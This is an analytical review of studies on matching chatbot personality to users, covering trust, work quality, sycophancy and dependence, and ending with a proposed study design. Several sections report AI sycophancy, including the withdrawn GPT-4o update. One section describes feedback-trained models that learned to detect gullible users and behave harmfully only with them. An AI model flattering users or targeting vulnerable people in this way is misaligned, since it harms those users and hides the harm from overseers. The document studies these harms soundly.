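The sign is negative because Carla is the match for extraverts. The solution is x = 0.48 and y = 0.42. The same method works for appropriateness.

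| Rating | Sophia's lead among introverts | Sophia's lead among extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Appropriateness | 1.13 | 0.53 |

Introverts and extraverts both trusted Sophia, the introverted chatbot, more than the extraverted one, and the difference was almost as large among extraverts. Matching may have had a real effect on appropriateness, but Sophia was still the better choice for both groups. Giving everyone Sophia would have produced an average trust rating of 3.68, compared with 3.52 for matching. Fernau and colleagues suggest that people expect formality when they talk about jobs.

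Participants don't seem to have noticed the match either. When asked which chatbot had adapted to them personally, introverts and extraverts did not give significantly different answers.

### Why a medium personality looks like a good match

Rahman and Desai had 150 American adults take a 20-question Big Five test and then spend up to ten minutes planning a day in New York with a GPT-4o chatbot. The prompt set all five of the chatbot's traits to low, medium or high, with 50 people in each group. When asked about culture in Manhattan, the low version plainly suggested a Broadway show or a museum. The high version began "Manhattan is like a cultural playground! How exciting!", according to Northeastern Global News' *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits*.

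The medium version beat the low version on all six ratings, including trust, enjoyment and perceived intelligence, and it beat the high version on perceived intelligence and likeability. One participant compared the high version to "a teenage cheerleader". The low version was at a disadvantage because low settings on every trait describe someone careless, disagreeable and anxious as well as quiet.

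Rahman and Desai also report that people gave higher ratings to a chatbot closer to their own personality. They measured closeness with an alignment score,

alignment = 1 - d/√80,

where d is the distance between the person's five trait scores and the chatbot's settings, all on scales from 1 to 5. The largest possible distance is √80, which is a gap of 4 points on every trait. Alignment correlated with all six ratings, at 0.23 to 0.30.

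These correlations provide little evidence about matching, because the medium version is close to almost everybody. Nobody can be more than 2 points from the middle of a scale, so alignment with the medium version is never below 0.5.

| Chatbot | Typical (median) alignment | Average trust, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 5.30 |
| Medium | 0.72 | 5.79 |
| High | 0.54 | 5.52 |

Alignment would go with higher ratings even if everyone simply liked the medium version best, so Rahman and Desai compared people who had used the same version. Most of the relationship between alignment and ratings then disappeared. Only trust was still significantly related to alignment, and that result was borderline (p = 0.049 in one test and 0.084 in another).

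Rahman and Desai also sorted participants into three groups by how well the chatbot fitted them, and the "well-aligned" group gave the highest ratings. But 77% of that group had used the medium version, and 98% of the worst-aligned group had used the low one, so the groups largely match the three chatbot versions. Their experiment is decent evidence for a moderate default in trip planning, but the headline claim about shared traits goes well beyond that evidence.

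### An anxious chatbot for anxious people

Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for similarity in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*. In each of their three experiments, people had a friendly chat with two versions of a chatbot, both of which they knew were AI, and then rated how close they felt to each.

In the first experiment, GPT-4 wrote either like an anxious person or like a calm one. The 89 people in the analysis filled in a symptom checklist after the chats, so the chats may have affected their answers. More anxious people felt closer to the anxious chatbot than less anxious people did (a correlation of 0.30). People's own anxiety was not significantly related to how they felt about the calm one.

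Anxious people did not necessarily prefer the anxious chatbot. On a scale from -2 to 2, the calm version averaged 0.61 and the anxious one -0.20, a gap of 0.81. If the gap changes roughly linearly with users' anxiety, the published figures imply that it shrinks by about 0.3 points for each standard deviation of anxiety. Only someone well over two standard deviations above average in anxiety would then feel as close to the anxious chatbot as to the calm one.

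UX Magazine warns that a chatbot tuned for rapport would learn to match users' anxiety, and that users would then write more anxiously. The effect on users is plausible, because people did write more negative messages to the anxious version. But it is doubtful that the chatbot would learn to match their anxiety, because a company that only wanted its chatbot to be liked would choose the calm version for nearly everyone.

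The closeness score may also overstate how much people like a chatbot that resembles them, because two of the six ratings it averages ask whether the chatbot seemed similar to the user or different. Someone who recognizes their own way of worrying in the chatbot will raise the score even if they didn't enjoy the conversation. Castiello and colleagues found that the effect of anxiety came mostly from feeling similar and understood.

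### Where the 64% comes from

UX Magazine reports that 64% of people preferred a chatbot that mirrored their personality, while about a third felt closer to one with the opposite personality. Both figures come from the third experiment by Castiello and colleagues, who preregistered their main predictions and analysis (published them in advance). OneReach.ai, whose platform they used, partly funded the research, and one of the researchers advises the company.

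One hundred people took a 44-question Big Five test and then exchanged messages with two versions of GPT-4.1. The mirror version had the user's scores on all five traits, and the inverse version had the opposite scores. In a planned comparison, people felt closer to the mirror version by 0.57 standard deviations, a solid effect. The 95% confidence interval for the 64% runs from about 54% to 73%.

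However, this design can't easily separate similarity from a popular style. The mirror version sets B equal to A, and the inverse version sets B equal to -A. Putting both into the formula and subtracting gives

mirror - inverse = 2gA + 2sA².

Suppose similarity has no effect (s is zero), but everyone likes an agreeable chatbot. Agreeable users would then prefer a chatbot that mirrors their personality, while disagreeable users would prefer one with the opposite personality. Most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable (Rahman and Desai's participants averaged 4.0 out of 5), so users overall would prefer the mirror, and a minority would choose their opposite.

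Some of the results fit this explanation. The mirror version wrote far more positive messages than the inverse, and fewer negative ones. In an exploratory analysis, agreeable and extraverted people preferred the mirror more strongly, as expected if agreeable and extraverted chatbots are popular. The result for neuroticism fits less well. If people dislike anxious chatbots, neurotic users should have preferred their inverse, but the trend went the other way, though it was not significant.

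As Castiello and colleagues predicted, people with more extreme personalities showed a stronger preference for the chatbot that mirrored them (p = 0.045). This is only weak evidence that people prefer chatbots similar to themselves, because an extreme score in a group of mostly agreeable people is often a very agreeable one. A better test would check whether disagreeable people like a disagreeable chatbot.

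Low agreeableness may help identify the third of participants who preferred the inverse, although UX Magazine concludes that no trait does. The regression predicted how much higher people rated the mirror than the inverse, so if high agreeableness goes with a larger gap, low agreeableness goes with a smaller one and perhaps with a preference for the inverse. Some of the third may also have rated the inverse higher by chance. If everybody had the same mild preference for the mirror, and ratings varied randomly around it as much as they did in the experiment, about 28% would still rate the inverse higher after one chat with each.

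### Shared opinions matter more

The largest experiment is *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* by Maximilian Eder, Clemens Lechner and Maurice Jakesch. They recruited 1,000 people to represent the UK population, measured their extraversion with a standard questionnaire, and asked their opinion on a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich. Each person then debated the topic for three to five minutes with GPT-5, which was told to be extraverted or introverted and to argue for or against the motion. The researchers varied style and opinion separately, so they could directly compare the effects of matching a person's personality and matching their opinion.

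Eder and colleagues preregistered the prediction that people would prefer a chatbot with a personality similar to their own. For extraversion, they found something closer to the opposite. This table uses their regression to compare the introverted chatbot with the extraverted one for people one point below and one point above the middle of the extraversion scale, which runs from -2 to 2.

| Rating (1 to 5) | Introverts: introverted minus extraverted chatbot | Extraverts: introverted minus extraverted chatbot |
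|---|---|---|
| Trust | -0.30 | +0.16 |
| Competence | -0.27 | +0.09 |
| Satisfaction | -0.41 | -0.05 |

Introverts preferred the extraverted chatbot on all three ratings. Extraverts rated the two chatbots about the same, and the small differences could easily be chance. The interaction is statistically significant for each rating, but it isn't clearly disordinal, because extraverts had no clear preference. Eder and colleagues describe the average difference in satisfaction as non-significant in their text, but the difference in their regression table is 0.23 points in favour of the extraverted chatbot, with p below 0.001.

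People trusted a chatbot more when it shared their opinion. Those moderately in favour of the motion trusted the chatbot that argued for it 0.47 points more than the one that argued against it, and those moderately against the motion trusted the opposing chatbot 0.59 points more. On average, sharing the user's opinion raised trust by about 0.53 points, while sharing their level of extraversion lowered it by about 0.23.

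Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles can make a chatbot more sycophantic. If a personalised chatbot also agrees with its users more often, their trust may rise because of the agreement, and a company that uses trust to measure whether an adapted tone works may mistakenly credit the tone.

People's ratings also poorly predicted how the chatbot affected them. They rated the chatbot that shared their opinion as more persuasive, but they changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed. Part of this change may be a statistical effect, because people who give an unusually strong opinion once tend to give a milder one the next time, whoever they have talked to. Eder and colleagues could not measure this effect because they had no comparison group that did not use a chatbot. Ratings and behaviour also did not match in the NAVI experiment.

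### Two opposite results for extraversion

In their second experiment, Castiello and colleagues also tested extraversion and found the reverse of Eder and colleagues' result. The 97 people in the analysis chatted with an extraverted and an introverted version of GPT-4, then took a 44-question personality test. More extraverted people felt closer to the extraverted version (a correlation of 0.28), but extraversion made no difference to ratings of the introverted one, and this interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.035).

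Eder and colleagues asked afterwards whether the chatbot was reliable, capable and enjoyable, whereas the other team's closeness score includes feeling similar to it. An extravert can feel similar to a chatbot without trusting it any more than an introvert does.

The conversations also differed. Castiello and colleagues' participants chatted aimlessly with a chatbot that wrote like a friend, while Eder and colleagues' participants had to keep up a debate. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts found this harder when the chatbot was reserved, because they had to take the lead. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing a result they hadn't predicted, so it needs its own test. If it is right, the benefit comes from a chatbot that keeps the conversation going, and might disappear when someone only wants an email rewritten.

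Chance could also explain these results. Neither interaction's p-value is far below the usual threshold for significance, and Eder and colleagues tested several outcomes. Their sample is ten times larger, but each person saw only one chatbot, which makes the comparison less precise. Their model of extraversion explained only about 1% of the variation in trust. Matching a chatbot's extraversion to the user's probably has a small effect, and nobody can yet predict its direction.

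The popular style also changed with the task. People liked the formal, introverted chatbot for job advice, the extraverted one for a debate and the moderate one for planning a trip. The prompts and models differed too, so the task may not fully explain the change. Still, the pattern resembles the advertising results of Xu and colleagues, in which the topic often mattered as much as the reader's personality.

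### Copying the user's style turn by turn

In all of these experiments, the researchers learned people's traits from questionnaires. *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) came closer to inferred personalisation, because its chatbot adapted to what people typed. In this study, 162 American adults chatted for ten minutes with a companion chatbot running on GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. For half of them, the chatbot kept to one style, "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the other half, before each reply, software counted common words such as pronouns and prepositions in the user's last five messages. It then gave the model a style instruction, for example to write in a casual and social tone.

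People found the fixed chatbot more satisfying (p = 0.009), more humanlike (p = 0.022) and more personal (p = 0.046) than the adaptive one, although Brandt and Wang had predicted that they would prefer the adaptive one. They even rated the fixed chatbot as better adapted to the way they talked, at 4.14 out of 5 compared with 3.74 (p = 0.003). Brandt and Wang call this the "Adaptation Paradox". The first three results are from a set of seven outcomes and would not survive a strict correction for that many tests, but the evidence for the difference in perceived adaptation is stronger.

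Averaged over the conversation, the adaptive chatbot resembled its users about as closely as the fixed one did, measured by their choice of common words, although the fixed chatbot drifted away over time and the adaptive one didn't. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a changing style more than the effect of a similar one. Based on exploratory analysis, Brandt and Wang suspect that the changes made the chatbot seem incoherent, as if it kept breaking character, but they have not tested this directly. Another possible explanation is that people like a friendly, moderately formal companion, and the adaptive instructions kept pulling the model away from that style.

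A chatbot that estimated a user's style once and then kept to it might avoid the problem. Brandt and Wang recommend something similar, with smaller and smoother changes that the user can see. They also recommend giving users control, because people who designed their own avatar for the chatbot felt more rapport than people who picked a ready-made one. But those who designed an avatar did not feel significantly more rapport than people who had no avatar, and a result about choosing a picture may not apply to choosing a tone.

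Before the chat, Brandt and Wang asked people about their personality, loneliness and anxiety, but compared the two styles only on average. Some users may have enjoyed being copied while others found it unsettling.

None of these experiments tested a chatbot that guesses a personality trait and then matches it, and wrong guesses would shrink any benefit. An ordinary assistant guesses a single trait correctly about 54% of the time. If matching accounted for the whole difference in satisfaction in the job-advice study (3.94 against 3.58), a chatbot that guessed the user's type with that accuracy would get an average rating of 3.77, compared with 3.76 for choosing between Carla and Sophia by coin toss.

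## Effects on work, checking and dependence

People can enjoy working with a chatbot that makes their work worse. In *Human–AI collaboration*, people played a decision-making game with various AI partners, and a partner's productivity did not strongly predict how much they liked it. They preferred partners that left them something useful to do, and they disliked falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it. User ratings alone therefore can't show whether an adapted tone is good for someone.

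Experiments that measure people's behavior suggest two kinds of harm. Some pairings of a person's personality with an AI's may lower the quality of the person's work, though the evidence is weak. An AI that agrees too readily makes people less willing to admit they were wrong, and this seems to happen to nearly everyone, whatever their personality.

### Making advertisements with an AI partner

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 1,258 people in the United States 40 minutes to make online advertisements for a real think tank's annual report. Everyone first took a ten-question Big Five personality test. They then worked in a shared window with GPT-4o, which could send messages, rewrite the text, and choose or generate pictures. Participants learned for certain that their partner was GPT-4o only after the task.

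For each participant, the software randomly set each of the AI's five traits to high or low, which makes 32 possible partners. The teams produced 7,266 advertisements, nearly six per person. Other people then rated the text and the picture from 1 to 7, along with how likely they were to click. The abstract lists 1,995 raters, but only about 1,200 people entered the survey.

The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. The table shows the pairings highlighted in MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026) and the ratings each pairing affected in the 2025 version.

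| Person | AI partner | Quality of the advertisements | Ratings affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | Extraverted | Higher | Text |
| Conscientious | Conscientious | Higher | Text |
| Open to experience | Conscientious | Higher | Text |
| Extraverted | Conscientious | Lower | Text, picture, clicks |
| Conscientious | Agreeable | Lower | Text, clicks |
| Neurotic | Conscientious | Lower | Clicks |

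The first two rows support matching people with an AI like themselves, but the third doesn't. A conscientious AI appears in four of the six rows, twice with better results and twice with worse. Its effect seems to reverse depending on the user, which is called a disordinal interaction.

### What the pairings mean for one person

The word "lower" in the table is stronger than the statistics support. Ju and Aral's regression is a longer version of the interaction formula, with a separate b3 for each of the 25 pairs of human and AI traits. Each b3 measures how much the effect of an AI trait changes between people with the lowest and highest scores on a human trait. A negative b3 for extraverted people and conscientious AI means that the AI's conscientiousness helps less, or harms more, as extraversion rises, but it doesn't show that extraverts end up worse off.

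Suppose b3 is -0.5. If a conscientious AI raises the quality of the least extraverted person's work by 0.3 points, it lowers the most extraverted person's by 0.2. But if it adds 0.6 points for the first person, it still adds 0.1 for the second, so everyone should have the conscientious AI. Ju and Aral reported in 2025 that conscientious AI lowered text quality on average, which makes it more likely that it harms extraverts' work rather than just helping it less. But if that figure is b1 from the same regression, it describes only someone with the lowest score on every trait.

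People also have all five traits at once. For someone who is both conscientious and extraverted, two rows of the table support opposite choices. To choose a partner for her, a company would have to add up the effects of all her traits, including effects left out of the table because they were too uncertain.

Ju and Aral did not test such a rule. They assigned partners at random, which is the right way to look for interactions, but they did not then use the results to choose partners for a new group of people. So nobody knows whether personalised partners would have produced better advertisements than giving everyone the single best AI. The company would also need to know each person's traits, which chatbots guess poorly.

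### How the results changed between versions

According to the November 2025 abstract, a neurotic AI improved teamwork for agreeable people but impaired it for conscientious people. The abstract also reported that some human-AI pairings produced fewer but better advertisements, that others improved pictures but worsened text, and that results differed by country of birth.

The 2026 version focuses more on a few pairings that affected the quality of the advertisements. In a joint test, the pairings were significantly related to people's ratings of the social side of teamwork, but no single pairing was significant on its own. MIT Sloan's announcement doesn't mention neurotic AI or country of birth.

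This is a sensible retreat, because the 2025 version contained many tests. Its 25 pairs of traits and three ratings of quality made 75 tests of quality alone. If no pairing mattered, about four would be significant by chance, and 15 were. Some of the effects are therefore probably real, but the count can't show which ones. In the 2026 version, Ju and Aral used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among the results they call significant.

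The margins of error in Ju and Aral's 2025 analysis were also too narrow. Ju and Aral allowed for several raters judging the same advertisement, but they treated the six or so advertisements from each person as independent, even though that person had made them all with the same AI. If differences between people accounted for 30% of the variation in quality, the true margins of error would be about one and a half times as wide as reported.

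The comparison by country is the weakest. According to the abstract, an extraverted AI improved quality for Latin American workers and reduced it for East Asian workers. But in the results, the improvement was in text and the decline was in pictures, so they don't show that the effect on the same outcome reversed between the two groups. All the participants also lived in the United States.

In a 2025 study, people high in openness rated their teamwork with a conscientious AI lower for effort, cohesion, mutual support and balance, yet wrote better text with it. If both results are real, a company that chose AI partners by user satisfaction would take away the one that improved these people's writing. The text result remains in the published account, but the teamwork result is doubtful because only the joint test is now significant.

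### Too little pushback

Ju and Aral suggest that people working with an agreeable AI submit more advertisements but worse ones, because the AI doesn't challenge weak headlines. In the 2025 version, extraverts produced more advertisements with an agreeable AI, and conscientious people produced worse ones. These were different people, so the results don't show that anyone worked faster at the expense of quality.

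The chat logs give the explanation little support. Setting a trait to high instead of low shifted the AI's measured behaviour by only 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen AI with the high setting would show more of the relevant behaviour than one with the low setting about 54% of the time. The AI may have differed in ways these measures missed, such as the quality of its objections rather than their number. But a difference this small is a weak basis for explaining why people's work got better or worse.

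The explanation also covers only one of the three harmful pairings. The other two involve a conscientious AI, and there is no obvious reason why a careful, orderly partner would object too little. It might object too much, or insist on details when an extravert wants to try ideas, but that explanation would be different and need its own evidence.

Ju and Aral describe agreeable AI as "in essence" sycophantic. That goes too far, because an agreeable colleague can still point out that a headline makes no sense.

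### What the field test adds

To test whether the ratings predicted performance outside the survey, Ju and Aral ran 2,000 advertisements on X in early 2025, where users saw them nearly 5 million times. Some came from pairs of people working without AI. Better-rated advertisements performed better. MIT Sloan reports that better text brought about 7% more clicks and cut the cost per click by about 30 cents, while the 2025 version attributed the extra clicks to pictures and the lower cost to text.

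This is good evidence that the raters could recognise an effective advertisement, but only indirect evidence about personality. Pairings were related to ratings, and ratings to clicks, but the three harmful pairings in the table did not significantly reduce clicks in the 2025 field results. That analysis held rated quality constant, so it would have missed any harm that came from lower quality. Other pairings were related to clicks. For example, conscientious people who had worked with a neurotic AI produced advertisements that got fewer clicks.

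The 5 million views make the measure of each advertisement's success more precise. But the number of teams limits what anyone can learn about pairings, because each team contributed only one or two advertisements.

Ju and Aral founded Pairium AI, a company that is developing AI personalisation. This is a good reason for another team to repeat their preregistered experiment, although it doesn't invalidate the original. For now, the experiment makes it plausible that an AI's manner helps some people's work and harms others', but it doesn't reliably identify who falls into each group.

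### When the AI takes the user's side

Pushback matters more when someone asks for advice about a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 language models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. When members of an online forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

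They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict adapted from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or said they were wrong. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical chatbot. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the difference that support made.

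| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | +2.04 | -1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | -1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | -0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. The supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

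People nevertheless rated the supportive replies as better. In the first and third experiments, they trusted the supportive AI 6% to 9% more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair". A company that judged its chatbot by trust or repeat use would mistake this harm for an improvement.

The size of the harm is harder to judge. Cheng and colleagues compared support with disapproval and had no neutral version, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap may therefore exist because criticism made people more contrite than they would have been without advice. In the live chats, some participants may also have been right about their quarrels, and a person who apologises too readily could benefit from hearing that they were right. This second objection doesn't apply to the imagined conflicts, because the forum's members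 had judged the person to be in the wrong.

### Warmth without agreement

The first experiment is the most useful for questions of tone because it varied warmth and agreement separately. Some of its 804 participants read a warm, informal, human-like reply, and others read a neutral, machine-like one. Each style came in a supportive and a critical version.

The chatbot's style did not significantly affect how far people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship, and it did not change the effect of agreement on either. If the effect of style was measured about as precisely as the effect of agreement, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of nearly half a point. Warmth could still have a small effect, but not one as large as the two-point effect of agreement.

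Warmth did have one borderline effect, on trust in the AI's integrity. The published coefficients suggest that agreement raised this trust by about 0.6 points when the reply was neutral and hardly at all when it was warm. Perhaps criticism seems better intentioned when it is delivered kindly. The confidence interval only just excludes zero, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

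A friendly tone did not, by itself, make people less willing to reconsider, which is reassuring for a chatbot that changes only its tone. But when the Oxford researchers trained models to be warmer, the models also agreed more often with users' false beliefs, so a real product trained this way may cause harm even if a friendly tone alone would not.

Cheng and colleagues measured one part of scrutiny, willingness to reconsider, but did not test whether people checked facts or noticed mistakes. A warm answer could leave someone's view of a quarrel unchanged and still make them less likely to look up a drug dose. Under persuasion theory, a congenial tone could either increase or reduce scrutiny, so its effect needs to be tested.

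### A harm that hardly depends on the person

Cheng and colleagues looked for people who were immune to sycophancy but found none. The effects remained after they controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, and few traits changed the size of any effect. No trait significantly changed how much the chatbot's agreement raised users' trust in it or their wish to use it again.

There were two exceptions for people's judgements. In the first experiment, agreement did more to make people feel in the right if they already had a positive attitude to AI. In the second, it had stronger effects on people who saw the adviser as objective. The first is an ordinal interaction, since only the strength of the effect differed. The second may not be an aptitude-treatment interaction, because participants judged the adviser's objectivity after reading its reply, and agreeable advice may seem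 more objective.

Judging from its published confidence interval, the live-chat experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a 0.65-point gap between two equal halves of the participants in how much agreement made them feel in the right. For the effect to be positive in one half and negative in the other, the gap would have to exceed 2 points, so a reversal along any trait that splits people evenly is very unlikely. The experiment could easily have missed smaller differences, such as an effect of 1.3 points in one half and 0.8 in the other, or a reversal in a very small group.

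A harm that affects nearly everyone calls for a different remedy from one that depends on the person. A company can reduce sycophancy by changing the model for all its users, without guessing anyone's personality, and it would be wrong to protect only those it considers vulnerable.

### A gloomy chatbot that raised slightly more money

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, tested whether a chatbot's style changes how much people donate. They had 360 people in Britain and the European Union chat for three minutes with "Alex", a GPT-4o fundraiser for a fictional wildlife charity. Alex had eight versions, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Each person then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

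Donations did not differ significantly between the eight versions (p = 0.07), but people's impressions did. People found the pessimistic versions less trustworthy (by 0.22 points) and less competent (by 0.37 points), and felt worse after talking to them. They still donated slightly more with the pessimistic versions than with the optimistic ones (p = 0.05), though this explained only about 1% of the variation in donations.

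Trust and giving did move together from one person to the next. Each extra point of trust went with €0.97 more, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. If those relationships held for the chatbot's style, the pessimistic versions should have raised about

0.22 × €0.97 + 0.37 × €0.92 = €0.55

less per person. They raised slightly more instead.

The order of the questions may explain the conflict. People rated the chatbot after they decided how much to give, so those who had been generous may have rated it highly to justify their decision. Generous people may also think well of charities and their fundraisers. In either case, a company could make people trust its chatbot more without changing what they do.

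Genç and colleagues warn that pessimistic language could manipulate people by making them feel bad and therefore more compliant. The warning is reasonable as a precaution, but their results support it only weakly. The difference in donations was borderline, and people who felt better gave more.

The versions of Alex differed in content as well as tone. The pessimistic Alex had instructions to dwell on loss and death and never mention hope, while the optimistic one told success stories. The rational versions used statistics and the emotional ones used personal stories. Some styles were also hard to recognise. In a separate check, only about a quarter of people who met an optimistic, submissive Alex identified it as submissive, so the experiment provides little evidence about authority.

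These results are averages across donors. Genç and colleagues cite earlier research in which the best fundraising strategy for a chatbot depended on the donor's personality, so individual donors could respond to a gloomy appeal in opposite ways. A cheerful person might give to make a sad story end well, while an anxious one might close the chat.

### Loneliness and dependence over four weeks

Dependence takes longer than a three-minute conversation to develop. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks as they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness,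 contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

The first version, from March 2025, reported some differences between these conditions, but the revised abstract of October 2025 reports no significant effects. With about 327 people in each of the text and voice groups, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. So an engaging voice probably doesn't make the average person much lonelier or much more dependent within a month than a neutral one.

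People who chose to use the chatbot more, whatever their assigned condition, were worse off at the end, as were those who trusted it more. The March version also linked a stronger tendency to become emotionally attached to greater loneliness.

None of these links came from random assignment. Heavy use of ChatGPT may be a symptom of loneliness, for example, if people talk to it because they are already lonely. Amount of use also isn't an aptitude, because it develops during the trial, and trust is one only if researchers measure it beforehand.

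A tendency to become attached is a better candidate for an aptitude. However, its link with loneliness belongs in b2 of the interaction formula, because people who attach easily might be lonelier whichever chatbot they used, or if they used none.

The lack of an average effect could still reflect opposite effects that cancel out, if an engaging voice comforts some people and makes others dependent. The two voice groups together had about 650 people. By Gelman's formula, that is enough to detect a difference in effect of about 0.44 standard deviations between two equal-sized subgroups, such as a benefit of 0.22 for one and an equal harm for the other, but not a much smaller difference.

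Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it also can't show whether using one at all makes people lonelier. Testing that requires a comparison group without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included one in a smaller trial of 183 people. With about 90 people in each group, a trial like this would reliably detect only an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations or more. It could reliably show that chatbots comfort some lonely people and isolate others only if the effects on those two kinds of people differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

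## How to test for unequal effects, and who should set the tone

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to ChatGPT four days after starting to release it, because the new version flattered people too much. Users who tried it in advance had liked it. A company that wants to know whether a tone harms some of its users therefore has to measure more than whether they like it. It also has to decide whether the company, the user or the chatbot sets the tone.

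### What OpenAI's tests missed

Companies usually evaluate a new tone with an *A/B test*, in which they give the old and new versions to random groups of users and compare the averages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that in these tests the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. None of these shows whether people noticed a mistake or did better work. Return visits may also be a sign of dependence.

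The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including extra training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. The new model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's automated tests and A/B test both looked good before the launch. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later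 promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how much users liked the update or whether some kinds of people disliked it. Breaking the ratings down by personality might not have revealed any harm, because in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy harmed nearly everyone, and people rated sycophantic replies more highly.

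Harm to a minority is even easier to miss. Suppose a new tone raises the thumbs-up rate by 1 percentage point among 95% of users. The other 5% enjoy the tone so much that they stop checking what they read, and their thumbs-up rate rises by 5 points. The average rise is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2 points, and the harmed users account for about a fifth of it. A company that compared ratings by group would conclude that the tone suited the harmed users best.

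### How training on feedback can single people out

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes how training on ratings can create such a minority. The researchers trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were talking to a chatbot therapist. Most users gave sensible feedback, but a few "gameable" ones rewarded answers they should have marked down. Their descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, while the other users' descriptions implied independence.

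The model learned to use the conversation to distinguish gameable users from the rest. It behaved harmfully with gameable users and appropriately with the others, even when only 2% of users were gameable. In effect, it personalised its behaviour by inferring the type of user, though nobody designed it to. At that 2% rate, an auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no gameable users, and would otherwise probably see only one to three.

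Real users may be harder to exploit. A language model wrote these users' descriptions, including their vulnerabilities, so the clues were probably much clearer than in ordinary messages. Still, the result is a good reason for companies to test a chatbot specifically with vulnerable users instead of relying on a random sample.

### A study that could find the harm

Suppose researchers want to know whether a warm tone affects beginners and experts differently when they ask a chatbot about tenancy law. The researchers could test this as follows.

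1. **State the interaction in advance.** The researchers publish a prediction, such as "warmth makes beginners miss more errors but makes no difference to experts", together with the analysis they will use.
2. **Measure the aptitude first.** Participants take a quiz on tenancy law a few days before they use the chatbot.
3. **Randomise within groups.** The researchers sort people into low, middle and high scorers, then assign half of each group to the warm tone by lot. This prevents most of the experts from ending up with the same tone by chance. The analysis still uses the exact scores.
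4. **Fix the content, then vary the tone.** The researchers write each answer once, restyle it and check that both versions give the same facts. Afterwards they ask participants how warm the chatbot seemed.
5. **Plant some errors.** A few answers contain the same mistakes in both tones, and the researchers record who notices.
6. **Measure the work as well as the ratings.** Each participant writes a letter to a landlord, and a lawyer who doesn't know which tone they had marks it. Participants also rate their satisfaction and trust.
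7. **Follow people up.** A few weeks later, the researchers ask how often participants use the chatbot and how well they manage without it.

A significant result is more convincing when researchers have tested only a few groups that they named beforehand, as *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* explains. Researchers also need far more participants to test whether an effect differs between groups than to test for an average effect.

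Counting the errors people catch isn't enough to measure scrutiny, because someone who rejects every answer will catch every error. In this invented example, each person reads 16 correct answers and 4 wrong ones.

| Participant | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Difference in rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 62.5 points |
| Trusting | 0 of 16 (0%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 25 points |
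| Suspicious | 12 of 16 (75%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 25 points |

The suspicious person catches every error but is no better than the trusting one at telling right answers from wrong ones. A warm tone might make suspicious people more willing to accept good answers and make careful people miss bad ones. Researchers need both columns to see both effects.

Four planted errors give only a crude score for each person, but adding more would make participants suspicious, and anyone who finds one may look for others. The researchers also have to correct every error before participants leave, and should avoid errors that someone might act on immediately, such as a wrong drug dose.

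### Separating the tone from how it was set

If people do better with a chatbot that infers their preferred tone, the reason may simply be that it gave more of them a tone that suits almost everyone. To find out whether the inference itself helped, researchers need a comparison group that gets tones at random but in the same proportions. If the inferring chatbot is warm with 56% of its users, the comparison chatbot is warm with a randomly chosen 56% of its users.

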